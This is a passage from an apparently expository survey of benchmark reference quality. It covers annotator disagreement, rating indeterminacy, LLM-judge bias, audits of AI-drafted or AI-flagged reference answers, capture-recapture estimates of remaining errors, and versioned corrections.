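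Other teams use smaller panels. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, goes with the majority of three annotators, and a senior researcher decides the 4.2% of cases where all three disagree. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), an error counts only if both annotators flag it. This reduces false alarms, but if each annotator independently catches 80% of errors, both will catch only 64%. Applying this rule to drafts would increase undercorrection.

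The rule can also change how good an LLM judge looks. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares a judge with four annotators. The kappa is 0.70 against their majority label but 0.93 against the labels on which all four agreed. Questions that all the annotators agree on are probably easier for the judge too.

The verdict can also depend on who votes. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with crowdworkers on pairs of chatbot answers that two people from each group had judged. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups preferred opposite answers 9.2% of the time. The two experts disagreed on half of all pairs, so many verdicts had to be settled by a tie rule. Depending on the rule, the experts' and crowdworkers' verdicts were opposite on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs.

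These differences mostly averaged out in the ranking of the six models, which was the same for both groups under four of the five tie rules. But Jha estimates that if ten models covered the same range of scores, switching groups would change at least one model's rank 86% of the time.

### When one person would accept both answers

Votes also don't show which annotators thought two answers were reasonable and had to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They contrast forced choice, where a rater picks one option, with a response set, where the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply.

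When raters must pick one label, their votes don't show their response sets, meaning all the labels each rater finds reasonable. Suppose 40% of raters label an answer "toxic" and 60% label it "not toxic". If every rater is sure, 40% would accept the label "toxic". But the votes would be the same if half of the 60% found both labels reasonable and settled on "not toxic", and then 70% would accept "toxic".

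Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters for choosing an LLM judge. They used 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and fluency, and sampled each judge ten times per item in both formats. Their human ratings came from existing datasets that contained only forced choices, so they simulated the human response sets by varying one number, the chance that a rater who had picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one.

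The judges resolved their own uncertainty in very different ways. On the fluency of summaries, the same chance ranged from about 0.1 for one judge to 0.53 for another. As a result, the judge that best matched people's forced choices was often not the one that best matched their response sets. In one toxicity comparison, Mistral Small ranked first of eight judges by response sets but seventh by forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked first by forced choice, was 30% less consistent with people's simulated decisions about what to filter out. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports nine judges and a worst case of 31% in its final abstract.

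The size of the effect depends on the simulation. Some forced-choice measures that use the full spread of votes did almost as well as response sets until the simulated chance reached 0.2 to 0.3, and nobody measured that chance in real people. The models are also old, but the logical problem doesn't depend on them. Guerdan and colleagues could correct for most of the lost information using both kinds of rating for only 100 items.

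Correcting a draft is an extreme kind of forced choice, because the annotator submits one text and usually cannot record that a different one would have been just as good.

### One reference for a poem

This matters most for the 229 AlignBench questions on writing, role play and advice, a third of the benchmark. One prompt in Zhang and colleagues' data is for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. One model's version began "In the mumbling pot where the sizzle-hiss plays" and another's "In a kitchen-bramble, where the skillets sing". The annotators were divided, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to taste.

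If the first poem became the reference, the second could lose points just for being different, because AlignBench's judge has to list an answer's shortcomings against the reference.

For role play, the reference can settle an ambiguity in the user's request without anyone being told. If the stored answer to the PostgreSQL prompt is a bare database prompt, a model that introduces itself as a server appears to have misunderstood the task, even though the user's words allow that response. For advice, the reference sets an expected length. The two answers to the necklace question were 356 and 53 words long, and the shorter one looks incomplete next to the longer one.

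LLM judges make this worse. Zhang and colleagues found that these judges consistently pick a winner even when people are divided. In an existing benchmark, this unfairly penalized models for asking the user to clarify an underspecified request, even though asking is often the best thing to do.

### Alternatives to a single reference

The smallest change is to store several references and score an answer against the closest one. Two would be enough for the clarinet question. This works when there are few good answers, but a request for a poem about beans has too many to list. Each extra reference also adds a chance of error. If each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a set of three has a 14% chance of containing at least one wrong reference. And if one model drafts all the references, they may vary less than good answers do.

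Another option is to keep the distribution of people's answers and reward a model for predicting it. Plank lists several suitable scores, including cross-entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of people who chose answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the probability the model gives it. Lower is better. If people split 60 to 40, a model that predicts exactly that scores 0.67, and one that is 99% sure of the majority answer scores 1.85. But if the 40% simply made a mistake, this rewards a model for expecting the mistake. The shares also need many annotators, since with only five the standard error on a 60% share is 22 percentage points. Above all, the method needs a fixed list of answers, so it suits a question like the clarinet one far better than an essay.

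For writing, role play and advice, scoring criteria are usually the better choice. A criterion for the necklace question might be that the answer considers what the recipient already wears, which a good answer of any length can meet. Criteria don't end disagreement. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians differed on about a quarter of the criteria, and Chen and Zhang point out that experts in education, medicine and law often override written guidelines when a case doesn't fit. But a disputed criterion usually affects only part of the score, and other people can see it and object to it.

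Benchmark makers can also label a question as having no settled answer. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) uses a dash to mark sentence pairs that lack a three-vote majority and leaves them out of standard scoring. The "uncertain" group in HLE-Verified is a more recent example. Such labels are honest, but benchmark makers can end up applying them to every hard question, and a benchmark that drops those questions no longer tests whether a model recognizes an ambiguous one.

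Guerdan and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which raters get a "maybe" option and clear instructions to use it only when both yes and no are reasonable. This separates questions on which raters firmly disagree from those on which each rater would accept either answer. A question marked "maybe" can then stay in the benchmark, with full marks for a model that explains both readings.

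## Which procedures make corrected references more reliable?

Adjudication can settle a dispute between annotators, but it doesn't help when they have all accepted the same wrong draft. For those errors, benchmark teams need other procedures, some to help annotators find them and others to estimate how many remain.

| Procedure | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the draft | Anchoring and undercorrection | Work that the draft would have saved |
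| Recording sources | Plausible claims that nobody looked up | Extra time for each claim |
| Model critiques | Errors that a tired or inexpert reader misses | False alarms that someone has to check |
| Two independent repairs, then adjudication | One person's mistakes | About twice the expert time |
| Drafter and judge from different families | Extra points for resembling the drafter | A second model, possibly a weaker one |
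| Planted errors | A catch rate that nobody knows | Writing believable errors and removing them later |
| Versioned corrections | Scores that rest on different references | Keeping old references and model answers |

### Answering before seeing the draft

Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, used this order at the language-learning company Duolingo to label what a short text reveals about its speaker. For example, someone who says "My grandchildren are playing a lot" is an adult and elderly. Annotators in 11 languages made their own decisions before the model's output was introduced, to avoid anchoring. A senior expert then reviewed some of the disagreements between the annotators and the model, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

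The model's output was still useful at that stage because people had missed labels. Gao and colleagues compared Duolingo's older labels with the revised ones and found that the earlier annotators had rarely applied a label wrongly but had often missed about half of the texts that deserved it. These figures somewhat overstate the problem because the comparison deliberately included many texts on which the model and the earlier annotators disagreed.

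*WhoSaidIt* describes this order of work but doesn't compare it with showing the draft first. Its annotators also weren't completely independent of models, because GPT-4o had helped write their guidelines and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers had determined which texts they saw. Better evidence comes from the earlier experiments with pathologists and cadets, who seldom switched to an AI's wrong answer after giving their own. But the cadets often resisted its right answers too, so answering first gives up some of the benefit of a good draft.

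It also takes a lot of work for long answers, and AlignBench's annotators could hardly have done it. A shorter, untested alternative would be to write down only the conclusion and the main points before opening the draft. An annotator who had first written "the same, B flat" for the clarinet question would have noticed a draft that said "different". The list of points would also help annotators notice omissions, which are hard to see in a finished text.

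### Sources that someone can check

The AlignBench procedure called for a web address and a quotation, but a quotation helps only if it is checked against the source. In *What the Window Does Not Contain*, Alam (2026) used a program to check the quotations in Probity, a benchmark of 470 questions about venture-financing documents. A person had read each document and stored the answer with a supporting quotation. The program then looked for that quotation in the document and in the excerpt that models would be given.

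The program flagged 36 of the 470 items. For 31, the only problem was that the quotation wasn't in the excerpt, and for five, it was missing from the source text. In 17 of the 36 cases, the excerpt contained the necessary numbers, but the annotator had entered the result of a calculation as if it were a quotation. A team should therefore record calculations separately from quotations. The program also couldn't check 49 labels against their source documents. Alam reports these labels separately instead of counting them as correct.

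Such a program takes little effort to run once the quotations exist. It can confirm that a quotation is real, but not that the quotation settles the question, as in AlignBench's clarinet example. Someone still has to read the quotation in context, which might have caught the hemoglobin level recorded as albumin in MedCalc-Bench.

### What a model's flag is worth

Models can also point out likely errors, as CriticGPT did with code, but people then have to deal with the false alarms. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, counted both in eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They had ten models answer the questions and flagged a reference when at least half of the models with a readable answer agreed on a different one. This gave 1,140 flags. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of them against authoritative sources on the web:

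| Verdict | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference wrong, models right | 238 | 23.8% |
| Both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Reference right | 653 | 65.4% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

One confirmed error was simple arithmetic. The question asked for the length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data, and the reference answer was 60 bytes instead of 52. Two people reviewed 50 of GPT-5.4's verdicts and upheld 46.

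The 23.8% is the precision of the flags, meaning the share of checked flags that turned out to be this kind of error. The error rate across all 48,662 questions is much lower, because the flagged questions were the suspicious ones. The 238 confirmed errors are 0.5% of all the questions, but the true rate is probably higher, because nobody checked the questions without flags.

An estimate for the whole benchmark also requires a sample of the unflagged questions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, sampled the unflagged questions in Spider-Realistic, a set of 508 questions about databases. Each reference is a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and can look right but fail when it runs. For example, one question asks for the phone number of a student called Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case, but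 the database stores the names with capitals, so the query finds nobody.

An AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, had flagged the references for 73 of the questions as suspect. Two database engineers checked all 73, plus two control samples of 40. They ran every query without knowing which group it came from or how any model had answered. Liu, Qiao and colleagues had preregistered the audit, fixing the rule for interpreting the result before they had any of the engineers' labels. They would count the flags as supported if at least 40% of the flagged references were defective and that rate was at least 25 percentage points higher than among the questions the AI had examined but not flagged.

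| Group | Questions | Checked | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 73 | 73 | 40 (54.8%) |
| Examined by the AI but not flagged | 130 | 40 | 8 (20.0%) |
| Never examined, because models' answers had matched the reference | 305 | 40 | 3 (7.5%) |

The flags passed easily, but they missed a lot. If the samples are typical of their groups, the number of defective references is

$$40 + 0.2 \times 130 + 0.075 \times 305 \approx 89,$$

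or 17.5% of the benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.2% to 22.8%. Correcting only the flagged questions would have left more than half of the defects in place. These references may not have started as machine drafts, but the same kind of audit would work for references that did.

The AI reviewed each case twice, and its flags were much more reliable when it flagged a question both times without calling the case borderline. The engineers confirmed 31 of those 34 flags but only nine of the other 39. A team with little expert time should start with flags of the first kind and spend the remaining time on a random sample of everything else.

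### Two independent repairs

The two engineers separately judged whether the reference was defective for each of the 153 queries, and they agreed on 94.1% of them (kappa 0.86). But one judged 56.2% of the flagged references defective and the other 45.2%, so a team with a single engineer could have reported either figure.

A third person settled the 13 cases in which the engineers' full verdicts differed, so adjudication added little work to the 306 original judgements. The second review takes much more work. If each of AlignBench's 683 answers took 50 minutes, about as long as the contractors spent on each piece of code in McAleese and colleagues' experiment, reviewing them all a second time would take about 570 hours.

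The third person was the project's leader, who had an interest in the outcome, so Liu, Qiao and colleagues calculated how much the 13 decisions could change the result. The least favorable decisions would have reduced the difference between the flagged and examined groups from 34.8 to 20.2 points. This would have weakened the conclusion to partial support but not reversed it.

These engineers only had to find defects. Having two people repair each answer separately, as in HLE-Verified, also guards against a bad replacement. But two people who start from the same draft can easily accept the same error, so at least one of them should answer without seeing the draft.

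A team that can't review everything twice can recheck a sample. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark in which two rounds of AI review had agreed on 1,400 labels. Two people rechecked each of 90 labels without seeing the originals, and the researchers changed two of the 90. They warn that categories with no observed errors may still contain some. For example, if reviewers find no errors in 30 references, the true error rate could still be almost 10%.

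### Why running the process again proves little

A second check is useful only if it can go wrong in a different way from the first. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found an example while auditing nine benchmarks on applying written rules. One of them, OpenExempt, uses a program to calculate how much of people's property is safe from their creditors. In one record, a married couple has a $48,900 car. The rules protect $15,000 of a vehicle's value per person and let spouses combine their allowances, so the answer should be $30,000, but the program applied the allowance once and stored $15,000.

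Xiao and Cai reran the program on 300 test records and reproduced every published answer, including this incorrect one. They found the mistake by comparing the program with the rules and with another part of the benchmark, which could apply the same allowance twice.

A short calculation shows the difference. Suppose that a reference has a 90% chance of being right. A program that always gives the same output will confirm it whether it is right or wrong, so the chance stays at 90%. Now suppose that a person solves the question separately, and that such a person is right 80% of the time and would arrive at this particular wrong answer only 2% of the time. If the person agrees with the reference, the chance that it is right becomes

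$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.02} \approx 0.997.$$

Asking the drafter the same question again, or showing the same draft to another annotator, gives something between these two results.

A correct final answer can also hide faulty reasoning. In one tax case from DeonticBench, another of the nine benchmarks, the reference program counted the taxpayer's father twice and left out the taxpayer. The two mistakes cancelled, so the exemptions still came to $4,000. This does no harm when a scorer checks only the final number, but an LLM judge that graded against the program's reasoning could mark down a correct explanation.

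### Separating the drafter from the judge

In AlignBench, the drafter and the judge came from the same developer. A judge from a different developer should be less likely to score text higher just because it resembles the judge's own output.

The evidence for this is indirect. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade answers, including its own, so they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and GPT-5.4's own score was only 0.22 percentage points higher under its own judging. But about 85% of GPT-5.4's gradings were for multiple-choice questions, which leave little room for a judge's preferences. On AlignBench, where most answers are longer, gpt-4-0613's score fell far more when the judge changed.

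A different judge still inherits the drafter's errors. Alam avoided this problem by keeping models from writing Probity's answers.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues found a similar circularity with databases instead of language models. They compared methods that estimate how sure a model should be of a query by running many versions of the query on test databases. In all 16 comparisons, a method looked better when the databases it relied on were also used to decide which answers were right. They scored how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on a 100-point scale. For one model, one method led by 8.3 points when the databases were used to label the answers, but by only 1.5 points when two other experts judged them. For another model, the lead fell only from 9.2 to 7.0 points, so some of the advantage was real.

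Using different model families to draft references and judge answers has little downside unless the best drafter is also the best judge. Some of the models being ranked will usually still be related to the drafter or the judge, so a team should also publish the ranking without the drafter's family.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The procedures so far reduce errors but don't measure how well annotators correct drafts. A team can measure this by mixing drafts with known errors into the ordinary ones and counting how many of those errors the annotators fix. The team can also mix in drafts it knows are correct to measure overcorrection.

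The planted errors should be as convincing as the drafter's own. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes a software experiment in which Briand and colleagues put 15 to 29 real defects back into each of four documents. People had made these defects while writing the document or had discovered them later. A benchmark team could similarly plant mistakes that its drafter had made on questions with known answers.

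A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors annotators catch. If they fix 14 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 85%. If they fix 140 of 200, the rate is the same but the interval is 63% to 76%.

Giving the same few errors to more people doesn't solve this. The 20 physicians who edited replies to patients made 80 decisions about faulty drafts, but those drafts contained only four different errors. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), which tested AI code reviewers on eight cases with planted defects, shows how much this kind of repetition can matter. Two differences had p-values of 0.017 and 0.019, but correcting for repeated runs on the same cases raised them to 0.0625 and 0.109, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

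### Estimating the errors left over

Two people who check the same references separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose that one reviewer finds 30 errors, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, the total is 24/0.6, or 40. The general formula is

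$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that the two reviewers found and $m$ is the number they both found. The lists contain $30 + 24 - 18 = 36$ different errors, so 4 remain unfound.

This method is called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate the faults left after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). The Chapman estimate, a variant for small numbers, gives 39.8 here.

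The formula assumes the reviewers work independently and all errors are equally easy to find. A shared draft violates these assumptions. Suppose the references contain 60 errors. Forty are ordinary, and the reviewers catch 75% and 60% of them, so they find 30 and 24, with 18 in common. The other 20 are so plausible in the draft that both reviewers accept them. The two lists are the same as before, so the formula still estimates 40 errors in total, which implies that 4 remain when there are actually 24.

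More generally, the estimate will be close to

$$N \times \frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\overline{ab}},$$

where $N$ is the true number of errors, $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the reviewers' average chances of catching an error, and $\overline{ab}$ is the average chance that both catch it. If the same errors are hard for both reviewers, $\overline{ab}$ is larger than $\bar a\,\bar b$ and the estimate is too low. In the example it is $60 \times (0.5 \times 0.4)/0.3 = 40$.

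False alarms instead make the estimate too high, as Takamatsu and colleagues point out, because one reviewer's false alarm usually won't be on the other's list. If 4 of the first reviewer's 30 finds were not errors, the estimate should be $26 \times 24/18$, or about 35. A team should therefore adjudicate the lists before using the formula. Splitting the work, with one person checking facts and the other reasoning, also makes the estimate too high, because the lists overlap less.

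In software inspections, underestimation seems to be the bigger problem. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. A benchmark team with two reviewers should treat the estimate of 4 as a likely minimum.

Planted errors can provide a second estimate of the total number of errors. If the two reviewers together catch 60% of the planted errors and find 36 real ones, the estimated total is 36/0.6, or 60 real errors. This is correct in the example only if the share of plausible errors is the same among the planted errors as among the real ones.

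### Corrections with version numbers

After a correction, old and new scores may no longer be comparable. According to Xiao and Cai, a team can rescore saved answers if only the reference or the scoring program was wrong. If the question lacked a rule that the model needed, adding the rule creates a new question, so the models have to answer again.

RuleArena Tax, a benchmark of 300 tax calculations, only needed new references. One line of the tax form tells the taxpayer to enter zero if the result is negative, but the reference program had left this out. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 and ended with a refund of $387, when the taxpayer actually owed $703. The fix changed 27 references. Xiao and Cai then rescored the same answers from three models:

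| Model | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT6 Luna | 241 | 261 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 |

The models' ranking stayed the same, but Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 answers to 4. Without version numbers and saved answers, nobody could tell whether such a shift came from changes in the models or in the references.

Some errors have no agreed correction. Xiao and Cai mark these as unresolved and ask anyone who drops the affected questions to report how many questions the original set had and how many remain. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a score rose because questions were removed, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on HLE-Physics.

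### What a benchmark should publish

These audits suggest a fairly short list:

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every original draft, with the name and version of the drafter | Count the changes and look for the drafter's influence |
| Sources, quotations and calculations | Check the facts |
| The reviewers' expertise, and whether they saw the draft first | Judge how independent the reviews were |
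| Each verdict before adjudication, and who adjudicated | Calculate agreement and test other voting rules |
| Catch rate, overcorrection rate and number of different planted errors | Estimate how many errors remain |
| Error rate in a blind random sample, with its interval | Allow for wrong references when comparing scores |
| Every version of the references, with saved model answers | Rescore models after a correction |

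The random sample takes the most work. If two people each spent 50 minutes on each of 100 references, they would need about 167 hours in total. If they found 10 wrong references, the benchmark's error rate would probably be between 5.5% and 17.4%. That range is too wide to settle a close ranking but narrow enough to distinguish a benchmark with fairly few errors from one like MedCalc-Bench.

Reviewing only a sample can also miss errors that are visible only across many items. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares two reviews of a large set of scanned documents sorted into 16 categories. An earlier review of a sample estimated that 8.1% of labels were wrong, and a review of every training document found that 8.97% were. The difference is small but larger than sampling error would explain, possibly because people who see a whole category notice inconsistencies they would miss in a sample.

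Readers need more than the totals to check a result. Liu, Qiao and colleagues released their code but not the engineers' labels or the preregistration, so outsiders can't check the 17.5% figure. They also didn't keep the prompts they used for the AI reviewer.

The original drafts take the least work to publish because the team already has them, but they can be impossible to recreate. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had helped choose the texts for *WhoSaidIt*, in February 2026.
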